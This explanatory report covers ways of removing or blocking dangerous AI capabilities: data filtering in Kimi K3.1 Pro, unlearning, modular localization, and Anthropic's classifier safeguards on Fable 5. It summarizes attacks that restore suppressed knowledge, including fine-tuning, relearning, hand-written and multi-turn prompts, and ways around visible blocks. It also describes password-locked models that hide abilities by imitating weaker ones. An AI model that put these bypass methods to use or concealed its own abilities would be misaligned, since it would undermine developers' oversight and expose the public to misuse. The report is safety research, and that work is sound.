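*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot traced some of the model's hacking skill to security-related text in the mid-training data, which is used between pretraining and the final stages of training. The rest came from security tasks that Moonshot had mixed in with others during reinforcement learning. Maier concludes that nobody had trained the model to hack on purpose. That is hard to reconcile with the reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for solving security problems, though Moonshot may not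 have meant to produce a hacking model.

For the public release, the company removed the security material from both stages and kept the general coding tasks. It then tested the released model and a version trained with that material on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, the core of many operating systems. Each model received the source code, the finished program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code the model had chosen, with the usual protections on.

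*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the version trained with the security material solved 90.5% of the tasks, the released model, trained without it, solved 81%, and the older K3 solved 33.3%. The full extra training therefore raised the score by about 57 points, and removing the security material lowered it by less than 10. Roughly five sixths of the improvement came from training unrelated to security, at least by Moonshot's sorting of the data.

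The cut doubled the share of tasks that the model could not solve, from 9.5% to 19%. The change in score can look small because both scores are close to the maximum. The two versions might be further apart on a harder set of tasks. But 81% is a high score for a model that anyone can download, and the released version was still far better at writing exploits than the K3 it replaced.

The timing of the filtering may be part of the reason. Moonshot removed material from the later stages of training and started from K3, whose pretraining data presumably included plenty about security. Rathi and Radford's medical filters also worked much less well when they were introduced partway through training. Excluding attack material from the beginning might reduce hacking skill more. No developer has published such a test for hacking, and this filtering would not remove the part of the skill that comes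 from ordinary code.

Moonshot's test also doesn't settle how omission affects discovery, because the model gets a hint about roughly where to look, so the scores mostly measure exploitation. Nobody has published a matched comparison that measures discovery separately. The claim that omission harms discovery less than exploitation still depends on comparing Opus 5 with Mythos 5, which may differ in many other ways.

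It is also unclear how much programming ability the model lost because of the cuts, since neither Constantin nor Maier gives a coding score for the version trained without them. The released model evidently still programs well. According to Kimi's launch post, it scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, just behind Opus 5.5 at 66.4%.

All these hacking figures come from Moonshot's own test. The British and American governments' AI testing institutes had examined K3 in July, and their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) put it at 32% on ExploitBench. TechInformed reports that K3 did not gain full control on any of the 41 flaws, while leading American models did so on an average of 20. Running ExploitBench on K3.1 Pro would be a good check on how much hacking skill remains after the cut.

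One outside result for K3.1 Pro looks less alarming than Moonshot's. BB Arena's *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?* tests models on 100 practice websites and web services without showing them the source code. In the ranking of 25 November, K3.1 Pro completed 12, against 22 for Opus 5 and 21 for DeepSeek's open model V4.1 Flash. The low score is weak evidence that the removal worked, because the ranking does not include the version trained without the cuts and a model can also lose points by refusing to attack. The company behind the ranking also sells security exercises for training AI models.

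Moonshot aimed to keep its open release from advancing what the most capable AI systems can do in an attack, rather than to make the model harmless. It argued that K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. It also wanted defenders to have the model, for example to audit old code that rarely gets a security review. By Moonshot's own measurements, DeepSeek's open model V4.1 Flash scored 85.7%, ahead of the released K3.1 Pro but behind the version trained without the cuts for comparison. Moonshot could in principle offer that stronger version to vetted defenders, but they would gain fewer than ten points over the model anyone can download.

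## Does unlearning erase a capability or only hide it?

Developers must filter data before training a model on it. If they find a dangerous capability in a finished model, they can instead try unlearning, a short round of further training that uses a small set of labelled examples. Unlearning lowers the model's scores on tests of dangerous subjects, often almost to the level of guessing. But since 2024, researchers have repeatedly found that a little more training restores most of the lost score, which suggests that the knowledge was still in the weights.

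### What an unlearning method optimizes

Training adjusts a model's weights to lower its loss, a number that is high when the model does badly at whatever the developer is training it to do. Most unlearning methods use two collections of text. The forget set covers what the model should lose, such as papers on dangerous viruses, and the retain set covers what it should keep, such as encyclopedia articles. The method looks for weights that minimize

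$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{forget}}(\theta) + \alpha \, L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

Here θ is the model's weights. The first term falls as the model gets worse on the forget set, and the second rises as it gets worse on the retain set. The developer chooses α to set the weight of the second term. In the simplest version, called gradient difference, the first term is the negative of the model's ordinary prediction error on the forget set, so training increases that error. Because the error can grow without limit, this version easily ruins the model.

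To see what α does, suppose the developer wants to shift one of the model's internal signals by 10 units when it reads about weapons and by 0 when it reads anything else. The two kinds of text have something in common, so shifting the signal by *s* on weapons text also shifts it by *s*/2 on ordinary text. If the loss adds the squared distances from these two goals, with the second weighted by α, it is (10 − *s*)² + α(*s*/2)², which is lowest at *s* = 10/(1 + α/4).

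| α | Shift on weapons text (goal: 10) | Shift on ordinary text (goal: 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 4 |
| 4 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 16 | 2 | 1 |

No value of α achieves both goals, but the result depends heavily on how much the subjects overlap. If only a tenth of the shift carried over to ordinary text, α = 4 would give 9.6 on weapons text and less than 1 on ordinary text. Unlearning should therefore do the least damage when the dangerous subject shares little with useful work. It would probably do more damage when used to remove hacking ability, because hacking shares much with useful work.

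### The method published with WMDP

The WMDP questions that O'Brien and colleagues used to test their filtered models were written with unlearning in mind. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) published 4,157 of them, on biology, hacking and chemistry, in *The WMDP Benchmark*. WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, with "proxy" meaning that the questions cover knowledge close to the hazardous kind. As a check, the team also tested models on 122 biology questions it judged too sensitive to publish. The models scored about the same on these as on the public biology questions, both before and after unlearning, which lowered both scores.

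Their unlearning method, CUT, first compares the model's internal signals when a prompt describes it as a novice in, say, bioterrorism with its signals when a prompt describes it as an expert. It then trains the model so that hazardous text moves its signals in the novice direction, while ordinary text produces the same signals as before. The training loss measures both goals as squared distances, as in the example above. Later studies mostly use a version called RMU, which pushes the signals in a random direction instead.

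Li and colleagues tried unlearning on two open models. On the larger, Yi-34B, the biology score fell from 76.3% to 30.9% and the hacking score from 45.8% to 29.2%, where guessing would give 25%. General knowledge dropped only from 72.9% to 69.0%, but the losses were concentrated in neighbouring subjects. The model's score fell from 84% to 46% on an ordinary computer security exam and from 56.6% to 27.7% in virology, while its college biology score fell about six points. Li and colleagues did not try to unlearn chemistry, because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the damage.

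The researchers also tested whether the unlearned model still held hidden knowledge. Simple classifiers trained on its internal signals picked the right answers only slightly more often than chance. An automated jailbreak that worked on the original model within 50 steps still produced gibberish from the unlearned one after 2,500, though they tried only one biology prompt and one hacking prompt. They concluded that CUT did more than mask the information. But when they trained another unlearned model further on security text, its hacking score recovered. They therefore recommended the method for closed models and said that it did not protect open ones.

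### Why a low score is not enough

A model can fail a test because it lacks the answer or because something stops it from giving the answer. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, distinguish between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model possesses a capability if some prompt would bring it out without supplying the ability itself. A test score measures only what the model exhibits with the prompts the testers tried.

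To study the difference between erasing a capability and hiding it, researchers built models that they knew had hidden abilities. The models answered well when the prompt contained a password and otherwise imitated a much weaker model. The researchers then trained them further without the password. In programming and mathematics, a few good worked examples, and often just one, restored most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred examples. Training on one subject also restored hidden performance in others, even when each subject had its own password.

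A simple rule hid these models' abilities, and nobody had tried to make them resist retraining, so other kinds of concealment might hold up better. Small models locked from the start of training, instead of afterwards, took two to four times as much data to unlock, which was still not much. The experiment shows that a model with a hidden ability can score badly and then, with a little retraining, improve far faster than it could plausibly have learned the subject.

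It is hard to say, however, how quickly a model must relearn forgotten material to show that unlearning only hid it. Retraining on that material teaches it again, and a capable model might just learn quickly. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test that avoids this problem. They start from a strict definition of erasure. For example, once a model has unlearned the year the World Health Organization was founded, its weights should contain no information about whether the answer was 1948 or 1949.

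The researchers choose facts that nobody could work out from one another, such as the years of unconnected events. They make the model unlearn all of them, retrain it on four fifths, and then ask about the remaining fifth. The retraining didn't include those answers, so if the model now gives them, they must have remained in the weights after unlearning.

They tried gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers on Llama 3 8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, using three collections of facts that the model had learned in pretraining. They then retrained the model on 628 facts and tested it on 157 others. Wherever unlearning had lowered accuracy on other material by no more than 5%, retraining recovered at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same retraining. That figure slightly overstates the recovery, because guessing alone gets a quarter of four-option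 questions right. If the original model scored 70%, a model that reached 88% of that would score about 62%, and its lead over guessing would be roughly four fifths of the original's.

Making the unlearning stronger did not fix this. In one run with RMU, the researchers gave the retain term so little weight that accuracy on the retained material fell to 25%, but retraining still recovered most of the supposedly forgotten facts.

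Facts learned in fine-tuning can be harder to recover. When Deeb and Roger taught the model random birthdays and then made it unlearn them, recovery was below 35% for two of the three methods. Tests that use invented facts, which a model can only have learned in fine-tuning, may therefore overstate how well a method works on knowledge from pretraining. For example, *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) reports that a new method, DareU, resisted relearning better than older ones, though less well than retraining from scratch. But DareU was tested on TOFU, a set of questions about fictitious people.

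A method that hid every fact in a different way might pass the retraining test without erasing anything. Deeb and Roger also point out that the test can't measure the loss of a skill such as programming, because nobody can divide a skill into independent facts. Hacking is largely a skill, so the best available test for erasure doesn't cover much of what developers most want to remove.

### Training a model to resist relearning

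The obvious response is to make resistance to retraining part of the objective. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, did this with a method called TAR. In simplified form, it minimizes

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{forget}}(\text{attack}(\theta)) + \alpha \, L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

The forget term now measures the model after a simulated attack, a short run of fine-tuning meant to bring the knowledge back. Each round of training simulates several attacks, measures how well they worked, and adjusts the starting weights to make such attacks less effective. When the team used prediction error as the forget term, the model learned to resist only the first few steps of an attack. Rewarding the model for being uncertain after the attack worked better.

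The tests of TAR used Llama 3 8B and up to 26 kinds of fine-tuning, most of them 500 steps long. The undefended model scored 70.5% on the biology questions. With RMU, the score was 31.2% before fine-tuning and averaged 64.9% after it. With TAR, the score rose from 28.1% to an average of 35.2%. But TAR lowered the general knowledge score from 67.3% to 54.7% in the biology test, and by about 11 points on average across biology, chemistry and hacking. Its protection was also uneven, as some kinds of fine-tuning that the simulation had not included weakened it more than others did.

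Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, then compared eight methods on the chat version of the same model. They used five attacks that change only the prompt and six that tamper with the model's weights or internal signals. Each fine-tuning attack used at most 16 steps and 128 examples. For five of the methods, the table gives scores on the WMDP biology questions and a rating out of 10 for conversation before any attack. ELM stands for Erasure of Language Memory.

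| | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70% | 75% | 71% | 7.8 |
| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% | 1.3 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 6.8 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 7.6 |
| Circuit breaking | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 |

Every method that left the model usable lost more than 30 points of protection. For six of the eight methods, a single step of fine-tuning raised the score by more than 25 points. TAR was robust, but it left the model barely able to hold a conversation, so Che and colleagues did not consider its robustness remarkable. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their comparison with filtered models because it was expensive and delicate to train. The filtered models withstood 10,000 steps of fine-tuning.

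Training on harmless text can also undo unlearning, sometimes with as few as ten examples. A 2024 study by Łucki and colleagues, which *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) calls the most comprehensive of its kind, concluded that unlearning was about as fragile as refusal training and other safety fine-tuning. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) argues that sentence structure is a hidden cause of such failures, which would help explain why text with no dangerous content can undo unlearning.

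*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) still describes lack of robustness as a critical problem of current methods. New defenses have also been hard to compare because researchers tested them against different attacks. *TamperBench* (2026) notes that dozens of defenses have appeared in the past several years and offers a common set of tests for them. Most of the detailed results come from models with 7 or 8 billion weights, and it is unclear how well they apply to much larger models.

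### Copying the unlearned model into a new one

*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) provides perhaps the clearest demonstration that a model's behaviour doesn't reveal what its weights contain. Distillation means training one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers often use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their models.

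The researchers trained one small model on English and Korean text and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the English-only model's outputs in both languages until the two behaved almost identically. Judged by outputs, this was in effect perfect unlearning. Yet when they trained both models on Korean, the bilingual model learned it much faster than the English-only one. They also trained a third model, starting from random weights, to copy the same outputs, and it learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. They found the same pattern when they tried to remove multiplication and division instead of Korean.

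A student that starts from random weights has no hidden Korean to recover, and the teacher's outputs give it little chance to learn any. A practical method may therefore be to unlearn first and then distil the result into a fresh model. Lee and colleagues found that this made relearning much slower with all three unlearning methods they tried, and in some cases the student did nearly as well as a model trained on perfectly filtered data. The student did worse when the unlearned teacher was poor.

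Training a student from scratch takes a lot of computing, and a halfway version called UNDO reduces it. UNDO damages the unlearned model's weights by shrinking them and mixing in random noise, then repairs the model by distillation. More damage makes the removed capability slower to relearn, but the repair takes longer. At its strongest setting in the language and arithmetic tests, UNDO matched the robustness of retraining on filtered data with 60–80% of the computing, and it needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data. Labelling is a large part of the work of filtering, so UNDO saves much of that work, but it still needs most of the computing required to train a new model.

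The evidence on dangerous knowledge is weaker. The researchers applied UNDO to Gemma 2 2B, an open Google model with about 2 billion weights, and tested it on the WMDP questions. Relearning slowed for both biology and hacking, but general knowledge fell by almost 5% on average, and some rival methods offered a similar trade-off. The researchers suspect they trained too little, since the distillation used only 0.015% as much text as the model's original training. Nobody in these studies tried the full procedure on a leading model. The method looks most attractive for a developer that already plans to distil a large model into a smaller one, because adding an unlearning step would cost little extra.

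### Is concealment enough behind an interface?

Defenders of unlearning can reply that most of these failures require access to the weights. Users of a closed model can only send prompts, and if no prompt retrieves the knowledge, it may not matter that the weights still contain it. Deeb and Roger agree in principle that removal is more than safety strictly requires, and say that making information hard enough to reach might suffice.

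Che and colleagues' results for prompt attacks give this reply some support. The best prompt attack raised the circuit-breaking model's score by only 2 points and the RMU model's by 8, leaving both far below the original model's 70%. The ELM model's score rose by 14 points, but most of the suppression remained.

But testers can't try every prompt, so such results show only that the attacks they tried failed. Deeb and Roger note that RMU resisted many automated attacks and then failed against prompts that people wrote by hand. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (2026) found that knowledge that seemed forgotten when the model was asked single questions often came back over several turns, for instance when the model corrected its own answers. Stronger unlearning helped, but by making the model's behaviour more rigid rather than by removing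 more knowledge.

Fine-tuning can serve as a cautious stress test of unlearning, even for a model that customers will never be able to retrain. In Che and colleagues' experiments, the better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much knowledge as the best prompt attack in 64 of 65 unlearned models. It did so in 60 of 65 when compared with prompt attacks that the UK AI Security Institute had kept secret from the team running the defenses. A model that resists fine-tuning would therefore probably resist prompts as well, but a model that fails the fine-tuning test may still be hard to break with prompts alone.

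A developer who only wants to hide a capability can leave the model's weights unchanged. *K-Bench* (2026) compares thirteen unlearning methods and describes a group that alters the prompt, the internal signals or the output while the model runs. These methods preserve general ability better, but they work only while the developer controls the software.

Hiding a capability can also interfere with legitimate work. According to the survey of unlearning for cyber defense, some methods teach the model to treat words from the forget set as triggers, so a harmless question containing one gets a worse answer. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) notes that methods that steer internal signals can produce nonsense instead of cleanly removing a capability. A vaccine researcher would presumably find a plain refusal more useful than nonsense.

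The reply also fails where customers can fine-tune the closed model or thieves have copied its weights. Li and colleagues suggest that a developer could apply unlearning again after a customer fine-tunes the model and before the customer uses it. The developer cannot do anything similar with stolen weights.

For approved users, unlearning behind an interface has one clear advantage over filtering because the original model still exists. Li and colleagues propose serving the unlearned model to the public and the original to vetted security professionals and virologists. The developer would not have to retrain anything in an emergency, but it would have to run two models and guard the original as closely as it would have without unlearning.

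## Can one training run yield a model with the capability and a model without it?

Unlearning begins after training has spread the dangerous knowledge across the weights, so removing all of it is hard. Localization gathers that knowledge in a removable part of the weights during training, so a single run can yield a full version for approved users and a trimmed version for everyone else. Maiwald and colleagues cite this as an advantage over filtering, which yields only the model without the capability.

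### Gradient routing

The idea dates from October 2024, when Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues published *Gradient Routing*. After a model processes a piece of text, the training program computes a gradient for every weight, a number that gives the direction and size of the change that would lower the loss. Ordinary training then adjusts every weight. Gradient routing first multiplies the gradients by a mask, often of 1s and 0s, that depends on the text, so each document changes only the weights the developer has chosen for it. The model still uses all its weights to make predictions.

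The researchers tried this on a 28-million-weight model trained on children's stories. They wanted to remove what it learned from stories that mention trees, forests or woodland, which made up about a fifth of the total. They added extra units to some layers, directed what the model learned from selected words in those stories into these units, and deleted the units after training. When only some of the stories had labels, this removed what the model had learned from them better than any other method they tested, including filtering. The method also worked on a model with 700 million weights.

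Routing can beat filtering because it limits the effect of documents that a developer fails to label. A filtered model learns from those documents as it would from any others. With routing, much of that learning still ends up in the removable part, an effect the researchers call absorption. In another experiment, they routed only the word "California" to a single internal signal, and that signal also came to represent "Oregon" and "Sacramento".

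### Three documents in a training step

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) introduced a stricter version called selective gradient masking, which divides the model's weights into a retained part and a removable part. Each layer of a language model contains attention heads, which bring in information from other words, and ordinary units, which process the result. In the paper's larger experiment, the removable part was one of the 32 heads and 64 of the 4,096 units in each layer.

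| Document | Removable part during prediction | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled dangerous | On | θ_F only |
| Labelled safe | Off | θ_R only |
| Unlabelled | On | Both |

Suppose a virology paper contains the word "capsid" (the protein shell of a virus), and the model should give that word a score of 10. The retained part contributes 4 and the removable part 1, so the total is 5 too low. Ordinary training would raise both contributions. If the paper is labelled dangerous, the training program still computes all the gradients but sets those for the retained part's parameters, θ_R, to zero, so only the removable part's contribution rises. After many such papers, that contribution might reach 6, which brings the total to 10.

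When the model trains on a football report labelled safe, its removable part is switched off. The retained part has to predict the text by itself, and only that part learns from it. This prepares the model to work after the removable part is deleted.

If another virology paper arrives without a label, both parts contribute to the prediction and both may change. Early in training, the retained part will therefore learn some virology. Later, the removable part already supplies most of the score, so little error remains to change the retained part. When training ends, the developer sets θ_F to zero and the score for "capsid" falls back to about 4.

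### Removing Spanish and biology

Shilov and colleagues first trained models of up to 64 million weights on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the knowledge to remove. They deliberately left some of the Spanish unlabelled. With 1% unlabelled, the trimmed model was almost as bad at Spanish as one that had never seen any, while a model trained on filtered data that still contained the same 1% learned noticeably more. The trimmed model was also worse at English, roughly matching the level the filtered model had reached four fifths of the way through its training.

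When 20% of the Spanish stories were unlabelled, 144 million tokens of Spanish went through training without a mask. The trimmed model was then about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, or 0.7% of the unmasked amount. This leakage was lower in larger models. But the researchers chose the unlabelled stories at random, whereas a real classifier tends to miss documents that look unlike the others, and the removable part may absorb those less well.

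In their second experiment, the labeling errors arose more naturally. They trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, using topic labels from Wikipedia's automatic classifier. An article on medicine or chemistry can contain plenty of biology without being labeled as biology. For comparison, a weak filter dropped only the biology articles, and a strict one also dropped articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. The percentages in the table show how much of an ordinary model's training computation it would take to predict each kind of text as well as the model being tested.

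| | Weak filter | Strict filter | Gradient masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 5% | 4% | 1% |
| Medicine, chemistry, environment | 93% | 33% | 62% |
| Culture, geography, history | 110% | 115% | 95% |
| Biology text needed to relearn (tokens) | 85 million | 92 million | 92 million |

Masking removed more biology than either filter and kept much more of the neighbouring subjects than the strict filter did. It reduced general knowledge by as much as training with about 5% less computation would. The filtered models gained general knowledge because they spent the freed computation on other articles. Both filters had already removed nearly all the biology by this measure, so masking had little left to improve. It might matter more in a large model that can learn a subject from the few documents a filter misses. The results were similar when the researchers removed military history and warfare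 instead.

A model treated with the unlearning method RMU relearned biology from 13 million tokens. The masked model needed seven times as many, about two thirds of the biology in the original training data. Shilov and colleagues found that the masked model relearned faster at first than a weakly filtered model of equal general ability, so part of its knowledge may have been hidden rather than removed. They also expect the masked model to use dangerous information in a prompt, as filtered models do.

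### How good is the full version?

Approved users would get the model with the removable part still in place, but in the Wikipedia experiment that model was poor at biology. It did only as well as an ordinary model trained with 15% of the computation, presumably because a very small set of weights had to learn nearly the whole subject.

Shilov and colleagues then tried a looser setting, with a larger removable part and some shared weights that could also learn from the biology articles. The full version's biology figure rose to 70%, and its other knowledge was about as good as an ordinary model's. But the trimmed version's figure rose from 1% to 12%, more than twice what either filter had left. In these early results, a developer has to either give up some of the capability in the approved users' model or leave more of it in the public one.

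### One module for each subject

The main follow-up is *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration between the company AE Studio and Anthropic. Their method, GRAM, gives each restricted subject its own removable module. They trained models with 800 million weights on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens each on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a little-used programming language that stood in for specialized code. Each of the four modules can be on or off, which gives 16 combinations, so a biosecurity laboratory could have virology without cybersecurity.

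When the model trains on a virology paper, training always updates the virology module and updates the general weights about half the time. On general text, training sometimes switches on a random module so that the model's ordinary abilities don't depend on which modules are present.

Deleting a module removed its subject about as well as filtering did, with little effect on general ability. The researchers compared five combinations, which required one training run with GRAM and five with filtering. They then tried to restore the removed subjects by fine-tuning the models on about half a million tokens from them. This undid most of the effect of an unlearning method called MaxEnt, but GRAM resisted it about as well as filtering did. The attack was small, using just over 1% as much text as each subject's original training data, and the researchers expect a larger one to recover some of the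 capability.

The tension between a good full version and a clean trimmed one appeared here too. In a test on children's stories, Roland and colleagues varied how often the general weights could learn from the restricted topics. They scored each model so that 1 meant as good as an ordinary model trained on everything, and 0.5 meant as good as that model halfway through its training. Going from never to always raised the score on topics whose module was on from 0.88 to 1.04. It also raised the score on deleted topics from 0.69 to 0.89. (Even 0.69 is high, because children's stories on different topics have so much in common.)

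GRAM did best when labels were missing. With half the training data unlabelled, the trimmed model scored 0.60 on the removed subjects, while filtering gave 0.85. Its general ability was only slightly lower. Roland and colleagues say they still need to study label errors that are not random.

They also trained models at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights. The larger the model, the further the trimmed version fell behind an ordinary model on the removed subjects, and the less it recovered under fine-tuning. Large trimmed models were still better at those subjects than small ones. The larger models recovered less at least partly because the fine-tuning attack stayed the same size while the training data grew.

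A simpler way to get several versions from one run is to train a filtered model, freeze it, and then train a small add-on for each restricted subject using a technique called LoRA. This resembles Rathi and Radford's proposal to put filtered material back later, and in the main test it did about as well as GRAM. It did worse when several add-ons were on at once and when half the labels were missing. If the labels are good and each customer needs only one subject, the add-on might be more practical, although Roland and colleagues warn that the small amount of restricted text they used favoured it.

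### Single articles and finished models

A method called NULLs works on a much finer scale. In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) trained a model with 1 billion weights on about 6 million Wikipedia articles, any of which they could remove separately. Each article uses its own combination of 100 units per layer, drawn from a shared pool of 8,000, plus 500 units common to every article. The model tends to store facts found in only one article in that article's units. Switching those units off removed such facts about as well as retraining without the article, and the model kept facts that also appeared elsewhere.

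That suits a publisher who wants one article removed, but a developer trying to remove virology would have to find every source that contains it. Ghosal and colleagues also tested larger blocks of text by removing the Harry Potter books, and the model resisted a relearning attack that reversed ordinary unlearning in fewer than ten steps.

All these methods require the developer to plan for removal before training starts. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (October 2026) instead proposes a way to localize knowledge after pretraining. It applies to mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small networks called experts. The developer adds new experts, moves the hazardous knowledge into them, and uses a light round of RMU to clean up what remains in the original weights. The later stages of training run on the full model, and the developer removes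 the added experts before public release. Because the cleanup relies on unlearning, fine-tuning could restore whatever it fails to erase.

### What nobody has shown in public

No developer has reported using localization in a leading model. The largest model in these experiments had 5 billion weights, and Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says the company has not applied GRAM to any production model and may never do so. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share all their weights, so they are not a pair made this way. Roland and colleagues don't know how the later stages of training that teach a model to follow instructions would affect the separation.

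There is even less evidence on skills such as writing exploits. Tests of selective gradient masking and GRAM have measured how well models predict text. GRAM's cybersecurity module was trained on research papers about security, networks and operating systems, and a model that predicts such papers badly might still be able to break into a computer. The closest test of behaviour comes from Cloud and colleagues, who trained a small network to reach two kinds of square on a grid, then deleted the part responsible for reaching one kind, which steered it towards the other. Writing exploits overlaps with ordinary programming far more than those two behaviours overlap with each other. Anthropic acknowledges that some dual-use capabilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate.

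A capable model might also work out the missing knowledge itself, as a reader pointed out in a forum discussion of Roland and colleagues' work. The reply was that this would take more computation, and that the developer of a closed model could watch for users giving it large amounts of virology material. Neither obstacle seems likely to prevent much hacking, because the user's code already supplies most of what the model needs.

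These studies do not test how to store the full version securely. If a developer runs one model and switches modules on for approved customers, the dangerous weights sit on the same machines that serve the public, and a thief who copies the model from those machines gets the full version. Keeping the module on separate machines would avoid that. In GRAM's 800-million-weight model, each module has about 49 million weights, or roughly 100 megabytes, so it would be easy to store separately and quick to load in an emergency. It would also be quick to copy, and if the trimmed model were open-weight, a thief would need only the module to rebuild the full version.

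## How does a public model block a capability that its weights still hold?

By June 2026 no developer had shown that it could remove hacking skill from a leading model. Anthropic wanted to sell such a model to the public, so it left the capability in the weights and blocked public access to it. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same model, sold as two products at the same price. Anyone can use Fable 5, which has classifiers to detect hacking, biology and chemistry, as well as attempts to copy the model or build a rival to it. Mythos 5, the restricted version, runs with some of those classifiers switched off.

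Anthropic ran real-time classifiers on earlier models to block a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, and exempted some users. Fable 5 extends this design with classifiers that cover a far wider range of requests, including much ordinary professional work.

### The path of a request

Suppose a programmer asks Fable 5 to look for security flaws in a program. According to Anthropic's system card, a small detector called a probe first screens the conversation, as it does all traffic, using the model's internal signals. If the probe flags the conversation, a separate language model reads it, and the two verdicts together determine whether it is blocked.

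Checking in two stages saves computation, as it did in O'Brien and colleagues' data filter. The probe uses signals the model already computes, and the slower reader runs only on conversations the probe flags. The reader can therefore correct the probe's false alarms, but it can't catch harmful conversations the probe misses.

Anthropic trained its classifiers for hacking on examples of forbidden exchanges, variations that imitate the jailbreaks it worries about most, and attacks from its own automated testers. A large share of the examples are long tasks that the model carries out largely by itself, because widespread abuse would depend on such tasks.

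If the conversation passes, Fable 5 answers. If it doesn't, Anthropic's apps switch to the older, less capable Claude Opus 4.8 and show which model replied, while the main programming interface by default returns a refusal that gives the category of the problem. Developers can choose to have Opus 4.8 answer instead.

A block is harder to maintain when users can tell that it has occurred. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with an invisible safeguard against its use in developing rival leading models, then replaced the safeguard with a visible fallback within two days. In a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the company apologized for the invisible version and warned that visible safeguards are easier to work around, so keeping them robust would mean more false positives.

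### The safety margin

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) divides requests into benign, ambiguous and harmful. Debugging is benign, and building a chain of exploits is harmful. The hospital programmer's request is ambiguous, because it clearly concerns security and could help either an attacker or a defender. The classifiers are meant to block both ambiguous and harmful requests.

The classifiers also block some requests that are probably benign. Anthropic calls this band of requests the safety margin, and made it much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. In an invented example, the classifiers score each request's danger from 0 to 100, and 100 out of 10,000 requests are harmful. Blocking everything above 50 might stop 90 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones. Widening the margin by blocking everything above 20 might stop 99 harmful requests and 600 harmless ones. The wider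 margin would therefore stop nine more harmful requests and 500 more harmless ones.

The margin also limits the harm from some jailbreaks. A trick that makes a request look slightly safer than it is may only unlock something inside the margin, which was unlikely to do harm anyway. An attacker who wants an exploit has to get much further past the boundary.

In early July, Anthropic published a finer division of cyber requests into four categories.

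| Category | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, other malware, moving stolen data | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Writing exploits, testing a network by breaking into it, finding flaws that other public models miss | Block |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models or tools can find, scanning public systems | Allow many, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
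| Benign | Debugging, repairing known flaws, investigating a break-in | Allow, apart from false positives |

It looks hard to decide which searches for software flaws to block, because the classifiers have to act before anyone knows whether a program contains a flaw, let alone how hard it is to find. Blocking only the searches that would turn up something new makes sense in principle, since an attacker gains little from a flaw that any public model can find.

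Anthropic later adopted a simpler rule, first for Opus 5 in July and then for Fable 5's successor, Fable 5.1, in September. Users may search for flaws in source code, the text that programmers write, but not in compiled binaries, the finished programs that computers run. Anthropic reasons that people who search a binary more often mean to attack it, since defenders usually have their own software's source code. Mowshowitz noted that this favours companies that publish only binaries. Open-source projects get less protection, because attackers can read their code as easily as defenders can.

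### Checks after the answer

A classifier that reads one conversation at a time can miss an attack spread over many, so Anthropic keeps all traffic on Fable 5, Mythos 5 and later models of similar strength for 30 days, including traffic that comes through other companies' platforms. It says it will use this data only for safety and not to train new models. It logs every time an employee looks at the data, and deletes it after 30 days in almost all cases. The stored conversations also help staff find harmless requests that the classifiers blocked by mistake.

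The policy changed the terms for business customers, some of whom presumably cannot let a supplier keep their data. Those customers can still use the weaker Opus 5, which does not require data retention for general access.

Since June, Anthropic has also used the model to assess its own conversations, as Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) describe in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*. After each answer, the software adds a short instruction, and the model returns an assessment with the type of harm and a priority for human review. On Fable 5, this method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. These figures measure agreement with another AI system, which also makes mistakes. Because the assessment comes after the answer, it can't block that answer, but it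 can help staff discover a campaign of misuse or improve the classifiers.

### How well the block holds

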